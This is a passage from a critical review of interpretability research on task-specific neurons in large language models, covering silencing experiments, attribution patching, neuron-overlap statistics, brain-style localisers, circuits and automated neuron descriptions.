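In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on seven newer models. The tasks were school mathematics, medical exams, physical common sense, translation and three sets of legal questions. They selected the top 0.5% of units by activation times gradient, keeping the sign, and included units in the attention layers.

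In Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, silencing one task's units usually had little effect on the other tasks. In the two Qwen3 models, it brought performance on nearly every task close to zero. Onami and colleagues then removed the units that appeared on all seven tasks' lists. In Qwen3 8B, this removed only 316 of the 5,529 units on one list (about 6%), but silencing the rest harmed mainly the target task.

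Onami and colleagues conclude that every model has task-specific neurons. The pattern of damage supports this, but the scores seem to depend heavily on answer format. Before any intervention, GPT-OSS-20B got only 11.2% of the physical common-sense questions right, although guessing between the two options would score about 50%. Silencing random units raised its score to 38.9%, and silencing the units selected for that task raised it to 23.1%. Silencing units is unlikely to have improved the model's physical common sense, so it probably made more of its answers readable to the scoring program.

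*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast using activations instead of gradients. The study compared neurons' average activations on mathematics or code with those on general questions and dialogue, in versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics or code. Permanently removing the 10% of neurons most selective for the target task reduced accuracy on it to zero, whereas removing the 10% least selective lowered the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score only from 94.5% to 92.2%.

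Performance on general questions and dialogue stayed relatively stable after Siam and colleagues removed the most selective neurons. But they scored those tasks by similarity to the original model's output. An answer with one wrong fact could still score well, while a mathematical answer with one wrong digit scored zero. Much of the damaged models' mathematical output was also incoherent, so the result does not show a loss of mathematical skill alone.

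Silencing more and more neurons and recording when each task begins to fail can make such comparisons fairer. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) did this in three models that process both sound and text. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the target task began to fail before the unrelated ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy at identifying the language declined after 3,817 neurons were silenced, while accuracy on the other tasks did not decline until 107,461 were silenced. Both exceptions were in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where the target and the other tasks declined at the same point.

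### Overlap, generalisation and forgetting

Neurons that several tasks share complicate tests of specificity, but they might help a model apply what it learns from one task to another. Leng and Xiong investigated this in Llama 2 7B, using six classification tasks and six that require longer text, such as summarising news. They counted the columns of both feed-forward weight matrices as neurons, so some of their units are entries of the layer's output.

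Leng and Xiong first trained the model on all the tasks, then silenced the 10% of units with the highest scores for one task. Average classification accuracy fell from 87.7% to 76.0%, compared with 84.8% when they silenced random units. Accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment task, fell from 92.4% to 84.6%. This drop is much smaller than in Song and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell to 3.3%, even though Leng and Xiong silenced twice the share of units. Leng and Xiong's model had been trained to produce the labels, which may have made the answer format harder to disrupt, but the two studies also selected units differently.

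Training gave a stronger result. When Leng and Xiong trained only a task's own units, average classification accuracy rose from 53.3% to 83.2%. Training an equal number of random units raised it only to 54.8%. The selected units are evidently much better to train for improving performance on the task, whether the training teaches a skill or an answer format.

To study generalisation, Leng and Xiong trained the model on three classification tasks and tested it on three others. Each set had one task on sentiment, one on paraphrases and one on whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the new tasks rose as they trained more units. The overlap between the trained units and the units for the new tasks also rose, but it had to, because training every unit makes the overlap complete.

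They therefore fixed the number of trained units and varied the overlap. The table gives accuracy on the new tasks in percent.

| Share of units trained | 10% overlap | 50% overlap | 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| 30% | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| 50% | 81.8 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

More overlap helped in every row, but by no more than 2 points. Without any training, the model averaged 52.4% on the same three tasks, so most of the improvement occurred even with only 10% overlap. Overlap is associated with generalisation, as Leng and Xiong say, but it explains little of the generalisation in this experiment.

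The model may also have learned to answer with a label. Before training, it scored 46.5% on the new paraphrase task, no better than guessing between the two labels. Learning this format would help with any classification task but not with writing a summary, and training on classification indeed did not improve performance on tasks that required longer text.

Leng and Xiong also report correlations of 0.79 to 0.97 between generalisation and how similar the weights of two tasks' units were. Each is based on only six models, three trained on classification and three on longer text. A general difference between those two groups could produce a high correlation even if similarity had no effect within either group.

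Their last experiment concerned catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier ability while learning a new one. They trained Llama 2 7B on a sequence of tasks, updating only the current task's units each time. After four tasks, average accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 47.1% when all the weights could change. After eight tasks, the figures were 70.0% and 34.6%. Training a separate model for each task did better, averaging 77.2% over the four tasks and 84.5% over the eight.

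Training only certain units therefore reduces forgetting, but the experiment does not show that these units have to be task-specific. Giving each task its own random set of units would also protect most of what the model had learned earlier. The previous training experiment suggests that the model might learn the new tasks less well with random sets, but Leng and Xiong did not include such sets in the comparison.

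### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, address two of the problems above. Their method, NeuronLLM, keeps the sign of each neuron's effect, so it can separate "good" neurons, which help with a task, from "bad" ones, which hinder it. It also measures the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options instead of the whole vocabulary:

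relative probability = probability of the correct letter / total probability of A, B, C and D

Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.4 and the other three have 0.1 each, which gives a relative probability of 0.57. If silencing a neuron halves all four probabilities, the relative probability is still 0.57, so the neuron isn't scored as important just for making the model answer with a letter. A method based only on the correct letter's probability would record a drop from 0.4 to 0.2 and count the neuron as important to the task.

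To reduce lucky guesses, Li and colleagues ask each question three times with the options in different orders, and count it as understood only if the model answers correctly at least twice. A model that guesses independently each time would still pass 15.6% of questions, compared with 25% if it answered each question once.

They used only five questions per task to find the neurons, then changed 100 neurons, about 0.03% of those in Llama 2 7B. To make the model worse at a task, they silenced good neurons and doubled bad ones. They did the reverse to make the model better. The table converts the relative changes they report into accuracy in percent.

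| Task | No change | Made worse | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising types of names, such as people and places | 60 | 28 | 75 |
| Dividing a sentence into phrases | 43 | 28 | 46 |
| Sentiment | 56 | 19 | 70 |
| Common sense | 56 | 28 | 61 |

Scores on three of the four tasks fell to just above the 25% expected from guessing, as one would expect if the model had lost an ability but still answered with one of the four letters. Song and colleagues found a much lower score for sentiment, 3.3%. The intervention also improved every task, unlike their amplification.

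The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons, from all good to all bad, and reported the best result. This also weakens their argument that changing both kinds works better than changing one, since the best of the eleven could not score lower than the all-good or all-bad mixture. Still, both kinds matter. In Llama 2 7B, changing only the good neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 42% of its original value, and changing only the bad ones lowered it by 45%.

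Li and colleagues also measured the format problem directly, on 300 versions of questions about names. They selected neurons with a version of the score that Chen and colleagues used for school subjects, which is based on the correct letter's probability among all possible tokens. Silencing those neurons lowered the probabilities of all four letters together in 272 of the 300 cases. With NeuronLLM's good and bad neurons, this happened in 47 cases. The older score had mostly selected neurons that help the model answer with a letter, and NeuronLLM's score still selects some of them.

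Many of the neurons were not specific to one task either. Li and colleagues selected 100 neurons that appeared on the lists for more than one task. Changing these neurons lowered accuracy on the four tasks by an average of 39% of its original value in Llama 2 7B, compared with 51% for neurons chosen separately for each task. In Baichuan 2 7B, the figures were 53% and 54%.

After Li and colleagues removed the shared neurons, the remaining ones mostly affected their own task. In one experiment on Llama 2 7B, adjusting the sentiment neurons raised sentiment accuracy by 11% of its original value and lowered common-sense accuracy by 12%. Adjusting the common-sense neurons raised common-sense accuracy by 11% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 18%. The model answered both tasks with one of the same four letters, so a change in answer format cannot easily explain these opposite effects. But only the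 sentiment questions quoted film reviews, so the neurons could be responding to the kind of text instead of the question about it.

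## How far the neurons of many tasks overlap

Silencing experiments usually cover too few tasks to show whether related tasks generally share more neurons than unrelated ones. Han, Andreas and colleagues compared 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Some tasks test grammar and word meaning and the rest test reasoning, so the study is directly relevant to whether neurons for properties of a text are separate from neurons for tasks.

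### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues selected feed-forward neurons by attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the answers to a minimal pair. In one pair, the answer to "86 + 15 =" is 101 and the answer to "86 + 16 =" is 102. Each neuron gets a score:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

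The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at the end of the first prompt and 1 at the end of the second, and the gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so giving it the activation from the second prompt should lower the preference for 101 by about 0.4.

Attribution patching gives a neuron a score of 0 if its activation is 5 on both prompts, whatever its gradient. The method would therefore miss a neuron that was equally active on every addition problem and inactive on everything else, even though that neuron would track the task perfectly. It finds neurons that help the model distinguish one answer from another, so they are closer to Wang and colleagues' skill neurons than to neurons that respond to the task itself.

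In a few of the tasks, the prompts in a pair give different instructions for the same material. In one task, the model has to sort a list in ascending or descending order, and in another it has to say which of two objects is easier or harder to stack. Neurons that score highly on these pairs do respond to the instruction, or at least to the word that changes. However, the study's main figures combine these tasks with all the others.

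Activation patching measures a neuron's effect directly, by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another and running the model again. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains, the number of runs is proportional to the number of examples times the number of components. Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million feed-forward neurons, so testing each of them on a single pair of prompts would take about 2.3 million runs. Attribution patching needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients together.

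This shortcut is less accurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with measured effects for connections between a model's components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large. For one connection, the effect levelled off as the connection's value moved towards the alternative, so a straight-line estimate was too large. A correlation this weak makes a ranking based on the estimates unreliable, although doubling every score would not in itself change the ranking.

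### Forty-six tasks in six models

The tasks fall into four domains, each matched to a network of regions in the human brain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the individual tasks in studies of people's brains.

| Domain | Tasks | Original and answer | Alternative and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses: stand | The actress: stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129: 3 | 130 − 129: 1 |
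| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck in the bath: floats | A heavy iron chain in a pool: sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition: joyful | Ali lost the competition: sad |

The formal tasks are nine on arithmetic, four on logic and seven on computer code or simple algorithms. For each model, the researchers used only pairs on which it got both versions right, and only tasks on which it did so at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time.

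They then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model), counting only neurons that pushed towards the right answer. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between the sets for every pair of tasks. Finally, they disrupted the neurons selected for one task while the model did another, by giving each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem.

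The table gives overlaps in percent and losses of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the models.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
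| All pairs of tasks | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In all six models, overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the four groups closely matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was 0.78. The domains were not separated by layer. Most of the selected neurons in every domain were in the middle and late layers, although a substantial share of the language neurons were in the early ones.

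The averages in the last row depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain had equal weight, the average overlap within domains would be 11.4% and the average loss 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

### What an overlap of 12.9% means

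Jaccard overlap divides the shared neurons by all the neurons in either set, so it is lower than the share of each set that the two have in common. For two sets of equal size:

share in common = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard)

An overlap of 12.9% therefore means that two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons. An overlap of 3.0% means that tasks from different domains share about 6%. If each set is a random fraction p of all neurons, the expected overlap is:

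chance Jaccard = p / (2 − p)

For the top 0.1% of neurons, this gives a chance overlap of 0.05%. In Qwen2.5 32B, each set has about 1,770 neurons. Two tasks from the same domain share roughly 390 of them, and two from different domains share 90. Two random sets would share about two. The true chance overlap is somewhat higher because the selected neurons are concentrated in certain layers, but it would be only about 0.1% even if they all came from half of the model.

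Tasks in the same domain share about 250 times as many top neurons as chance would produce, and even unrelated tasks share about 60 times as many. Yet about 77% of a task's top neurons are missing from the set for a typical related task. Some of that difference may be noise in the selection. Comparing two halves of the same task, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did for grammar, would show how much of it is noise.

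The separation between domains also depends on how many neurons count as important. The next table gives the overlaps at four cutoffs, with the chance level from the formula above. The losses are for Qwen2.5 32B alone, with each domain weighted equally.

| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
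| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With the top 5%, tasks from different domains share almost three-quarters as many neurons as tasks from the same domain. This fits Han and colleagues' conclusion that specificity is concentrated in the highest-ranked neurons. Lower-ranked neurons also affect accuracy, however. Disrupting the top 5% reduced accuracy more than twice as much within domains as disrupting the top 0.1%, and eight times as much across domains. A model's highest-ranked neurons for arithmetic may be fairly specific to formal reasoning, while many of the other neurons it uses for arithmetic also serve other purposes.

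The overlap expected by chance matters even more for large sets. For SelectInfer, Kabakibo and colleagues took the 40% of neurons in each layer that were most active on each of three tasks, question answering, summarization and translation. They report an overlap of 24% to 26% between tasks as evidence that each task has its own neurons, but they do not define how they measure overlap. If they used Jaccard overlap, two random sets of 40% would overlap by 25%, so the result is about what chance would produce. If they used the share of one task's neurons that are also in the other task's set, random sets would overlap by 40%, and the tasks would share fewer neurons than expected by chance.

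Another of their comparisons fits neither reading well. The top 40% of neurons for different tasks overlapped by 68% to 72%, and sets from different prompts for the same task overlapped no more than that, by 58.6% to 69.5%. The figures therefore give no good reason to believe that the three tasks use separate neurons.

### Misleading a model and depriving it

Swapping activations removes information and also pushes the model towards a different answer. On 86 + 15, for example, the swap gives the selected neurons the activations they would have on 86 + 16, whose answer is 102. Han and colleagues also tried two milder interventions on Qwen2.5 32B, setting the neurons to their average activation or to zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain.

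| Domain | Swapped | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The milder interventions reduced performance by 1.5 to 8.5 points, while swapping reduced it by up to 32.9. The model can evidently solve most of these problems without the selected neurons, probably because others carry the same information. The large losses from swapping show that these neurons can cause wrong answers, but not that they are necessary for correct ones.

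The neurons were still specific under the milder interventions, which lowered scores on other domains' tasks by an average of no more than 0.7 points. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found an average loss of 30 points on unrelated tasks in Llama 2. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which here compared only the probabilities of two continuations and so did not depend on the answer format.

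Another part of the difference comes from how the neurons were selected. Neurons that help with every problem, such as ones that keep the answer in the right format, would usually have similar activations on both versions of a problem and so get low scores. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many neurons all 46 tasks need.

### Vocabulary, templates and answers

Tasks in the same domain could share neurons because they share vocabulary, even if their reasoning had nothing in common. Physical problems contain words for objects and materials, and social problems contain words for people and feelings.

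Han and colleagues give two replies. The first is a comparison with the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right on 77% of the language pairs, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. On the reasoning tasks, it usually preferred the same continuation for both versions. Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). If vocabulary and the method were enough to produce the grouping, GPT-2 should have shown it for the reasoning domains too.

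That is good evidence that the datasets do not produce the pattern automatically, but weaker evidence about vocabulary. GPT-2 hardly reacted to the differences between the prompts, so attribution patching had little to measure. It also has about 200 times fewer parameters than the smallest of the six main models and may represent word meanings more crudely. A larger model that represented word meanings well but could not do the reasoning would be a better control, though it may be hard to find.

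As a second reply, they tested whether similarity between the prompts explains the overlap. They used four measures of similarity, from shared words to SBERT, a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Grouping the tasks by SBERT similarity matched the domains with an index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap. The other three measures scored between 0.04 and 0.36.

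They then fitted a regression that predicted the overlap of two tasks from their similarity and whether they belonged to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap, whichever similarity measure they used. Its coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three simpler measures but only 0.14 with SBERT, so domain seems to add less when the measure captures meaning better. A measure better than SBERT might shrink the coefficient further. The controls show that shared words alone don't explain the overlap, but they don't show how much of it comes from shared subject matter.

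These measures also compare only the prompts, whereas attribution patching selects neurons by their effect on the answers. The answers are numbers in arithmetic tasks and many code tasks, and words for feelings in emotion tasks. A neuron that promotes a certain digit could therefore help with several formal tasks without doing any arithmetic. However, Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems written in digits share neurons with the same kinds of problems written in words, which counts against this explanation for arithmetic. Adding the similarity of the answers to the regression would test this explanation for the other tasks.

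Prompt format is another possible source of overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The template is identical in both versions of a problem, so neurons that respond only to the template cancel out. The template may still affect which neurons carry the answer, as the question format seemed to do in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

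### Grammar on one side, reasoning on the other

The language tasks are close to tests for concept-specific neurons. Six of the eight come from BLiMP and depend on features such as grammatical number, gender and negation. Another requires the singular or plural of invented words. The last tests categories, so "sapphires, and other" should continue with "gems" and "sycamores, and other" with "trees".

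The neurons for these language tasks, which require choosing the right form of a word, overlapped least with those of other domains, at 1.0%. This means that a language task and a reasoning task share about 2% of their top neurons. Disrupting the language neurons lowered scores on the reasoning tasks by only half a point, even though most of the reasoning problems are also written in English and contain plurals and verbs.

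However, separating grammar from reasoning may not separate concepts from tasks. In the problem about floating, the original has a hollow rubber duck and the alternative has a heavy iron chain. A neuron that responds to heavy metal objects, whatever the question, would activate differently on the two and influence the answer, so it would count as a neuron for physical reasoning even though it tracks a property of the text. Likewise, a neuron that responds to pleasant events would help the model decide that Ali feels joyful after winning, and it might do the same job as the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in a model without a prompt.

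A different question about the same objects, such as whether the chain belongs in a kitchen, would show whether these neurons respond to the chain or to the task.

The language neurons don't form one close-knit group either. An overlap of 9.9% means that two language tasks share about 18% of their top neurons, similar to the 15% to 23% that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between different kinds of agreement. Most of the neurons for negation are not among those for gender, so "language neuron" is a loose label.

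### Localisers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions with a localiser, which compares activity on two kinds of material, such as sentences and strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same approach to 18 language models with up to 13 billion parameters, using ten in each experiment. They treated each hidden-state dimension at the end of each layer as a unit, and kept the 1% of units whose activations differed most reliably between 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words.

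Setting these units to zero severely damaged the models' language performance. Llama 2 13B's average score on three language benchmarks fell from 75.8 to 36.9, but only to 72.9 when random units were zeroed instead. In Gemma 2B, zeroing only 46 units lowered accuracy on BLiMP from 81.1% to 56.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

The results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. They looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, maps or records. They found evidence of specialised units for mathematics in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. In Phi-3.5 Mini, ablating the mathematics units lowered the score on a mathematics test from 40.3% to 32.1%, while ablating random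 units raised it slightly to 41.6%. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablating the mathematics units lowered the score from 48.8% to 39.8%, but ablating random units lowered it about as much, to 39.4%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also conclude that a model without its language units cannot do any task posed in words. This is compatible with the finding that disrupting language neurons lowers scores on reasoning tasks by only half a point, because the two studies selected different kinds of units. Comparing sentences with non-words picks out any unit that a model needs for reading English. The minimal pair "the actress" and "the actresses" is all English, so comparing the two phrases excludes those units and leaves the ones that respond to number. Nearly every task requires the units for reading English, but the number units matter only when number affects the answer.

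The severe damage may also have a simpler cause. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out that a few hidden-state dimensions have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. They argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select these outliers, and that ablating them wrecks a model whatever their function. The damage from ablating only 46 units in Gemma 2B is consistent with that. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference by the variability of the activations, so a dimension would not rank highly just for having large values. An outlier could still rank highly if it reliably distinguished sentences from non-words.

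A follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, cast more doubt on the reasoning units. They applied the mathematics and theory-of-mind localisers to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the top 1% of units did not lower scores significantly more than ablating random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units lowered scores the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating units selected with sums lowered scores more than ablating units selected with stories about beliefs.

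Four of the six models that Han and colleagues studied, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, were also in the follow-up. These four showed clear separation between kinds of reasoning with one method and none with the other. Localisers may fail here because the contrast is too broad. Hard sums have larger numbers than easy ones, so the comparison can select units that respond to three-digit numbers, and it does not check whether those units affect the answer. Jamaa and colleagues also scored the answers that the models generated, so some of the damage may have been to the answer format.

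### Whole circuits instead of the top neurons

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task almost by itself. To find one, they ranked the connections with a more accurate version of attribution patching, which calculates gradients at several points between the two prompts. They then kept as few connections as possible while recovering at least 85% of the model's performance:

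share recovered = (circuit's score − swapped model's score) / (full model's score − swapped model's score)

In the swapped model, every activation comes from the alternative prompt. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 0.8 above the wrong one, and the swapped model scores it 0.8 below. A circuit that scores it 0.56 above recovers 1.36 of the 1.6 difference between the two models, or 85%.

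Hanna and colleagues call five of their main tasks "formal" because they test linguistic form, such as agreement and plurals. The other five are "functional" and include recalling capital cities, keeping track of objects and comparing dates. The table gives the median overlap of the circuits' connections, and the median share of performance that one task's circuit recovered on another task.

| Tasks compared | Jaccard overlap | Share recovered |
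|---|---|---|
| Two tasks on linguistic form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlaps showed hardly any division between form and function, since they were nearly as high between the two groups of tasks as within them. These overlaps, of 0.11 to 0.15, were about ten times what chance would produce, because the circuits contained only roughly 1% to 3% of a model's connections. Some pairs of tasks overlapped much more. Finding a country's capital and finding a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

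The second measure did separate the groups. Circuits for linguistic form worked better on other tasks of that kind than on functional tasks, and circuits for functional tasks worked better on other functional tasks than on tasks of linguistic form. But a recovery of 0.11 or 0.14 is small, so even a circuit for a related task was usually a poor substitute. The grouping was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from single dimensions of the components' outputs, which they call neurons, but those circuits overlapped little for almost all tasks.

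Every circuit also included all the feed-forward layers, and most of the connections shared by all the tasks ran from one feed-forward layer to another. The tasks may still have used different neurons, since each layer contains thousands. Removing the shared connections lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Han and colleagues suggest that the broad functional category hides differences between kinds of reasoning. Their four domains are narrower, and their models were larger. But the share of the model in each set may matter as much. A circuit has to do most of a task by itself, so it includes many weak contributors as well as the strongest ones. The circuits built from single dimensions took up closer to a quarter of the model than to the top 0.1%. When Han and colleagues widened their sets to the top 5%, the separation between domains shrank from a factor of 4.3 to 1.4, so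 the two studies may differ more in how many contributing units they count than in what they imply about how models work.

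## Neurons described without a category chosen in advance

Almost every method so far starts with a category, such as French, plural subjects or favourable reviews, and looks for neurons that fit it. These methods can miss a neuron that responds to something nobody thought to list, or give a neuron a name that only partly fits. Researchers can instead start with a neuron, collect text that activates it, describe what the text has in common, and test whether the description predicts the neuron's activations on new text.

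### Writing and testing a description

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activations. Most descriptions scored poorly.

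Describing a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly can mislead, because those passages may share a topic that the rest do not. If a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens of a text collection, its 20 strongest activations are only 0.2% of them. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They found that the strongest examples for a unit in BERT could form a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. The compound-word neuron that responded most strongly to a fragment of German is a similar case.

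Sampling from the whole range of activations gives a fairer picture of a neuron, but a neuron with several uses is hard to describe in one phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that requiring a single description produces vague generalisations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead divide a neuron's activity into "modes", according to the other neurons it works with. They test descriptions in several ways, including whether the descriptions help to predict activations and to write new text that activates the neuron.

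A description can also be right about what activates a neuron but omit the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron makes the token "John" more likely in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only when it activates and does not mention John. The neuron has the same effect in both prompts, though their topics alone would suggest that it mixes computer security with scripture.

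Neurons are more useful when they are chosen by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* chose neurons this way, and they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Small circuits of neurons

Even a good description of a neuron does not show whether the neuron matters for a particular answer, so Arora and colleagues first find the neurons that contribute most to an answer and then read the automated descriptions of those neurons.

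RelP, the method used to estimate the contributions, calculates gradients in a simplified version of the model. This version fixes some quantities, such as how much each token attends to the others, at their values for the current prompt, so most of the remaining calculations are linear. Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two readings. If we ignore the gate's curve, readings of 2 and 3 give an activation of 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12. RelP halves both products so that the contributions add up to the activation.

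Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence structures, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons and 40 other pairs to test the top ones. With a good circuit, the model should still prefer the right verb when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average, and should lose that preference when the neurons inside it are set to theirs instead. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests.

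The 200 neurons are less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 neurons. But the model's attention layers kept working normally, so these neurons do not produce agreement by themselves.

Many researchers had expected neurons to be too mixed to form such small circuits, and had turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations through a larger set of units, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will have one meaning. With an older attribution method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of these learned units, but with RelP the two were about the same size. In two Gemma 2 models, neuron activations also did better than the feed-forward layer's outputs and remained competitive with the learned units.

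The result shows that few neurons matter for agreement, but each could also have other uses. In later case studies, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions.

The neurons in the agreement circuit look relevant to grammar. For "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons that mattered at "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers and encoded the noun's number, while those that mattered at "cars", just before the verb, were in the last layers and encoded the verb's number. One middle-layer neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, including Russian words and English abbreviations such as "EVs". Finding it did not require choosing the category "plural in any language" in advance, although the minimal pairs had already directed the search towards number.

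### A circuit for a question and a circuit for a sum

Questions with two steps show more clearly how neurons divide up a task. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons had high scores, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, producing the name of a capital, and producing "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

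One neuron mattered throughout the dataset. Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The neuron is a good candidate for one that tracks what the prompt asks for, but every prompt asked for a capital and contained the word "capital", so it might respond to that word instead. Questions about a state's largest city, some of which also mention the state capital, would help distinguish these possibilities.

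The arithmetic experiment shows why a description based on ordinary text may not reveal a neuron's part in a task. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contributions depended on the last digit of the answer. They found such neurons for all ten digits. One neuron had an AUC of 0.99 for sums ending in 7, but its automated description concerns years, such as those ending in 7, in text about American presidents and history.

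The neuron's description and its role in arithmetic may come from the same feature, a number that ends in 7. A search for skill neurons using sums could select this neuron because it helps to produce the answer, and a search for concept neurons using historical text could select it because it responds to certain years. As a check, the researchers also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. They found almost none, apart from one for odd sums and one linked to divisibility by 5, and both of these properties also depend on the last digit.

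### Perfect separation without control

Arora and colleagues used 54 prompts, which asked for the opposite of each of six words, such as "hot" and "big", in each of nine languages. They then looked for neurons whose contributions separated the prompts by language, by word, or by the scale the word lies on, such as temperature.

| Property | Number of values | Neurons with strong separation | Where most of them are |
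|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9 | hundreds | throughout, with a peak in the last layers |
| Word in question | 6 | tens | early and middle layers |
| Scale of meaning | 3 | tens | middle layers |

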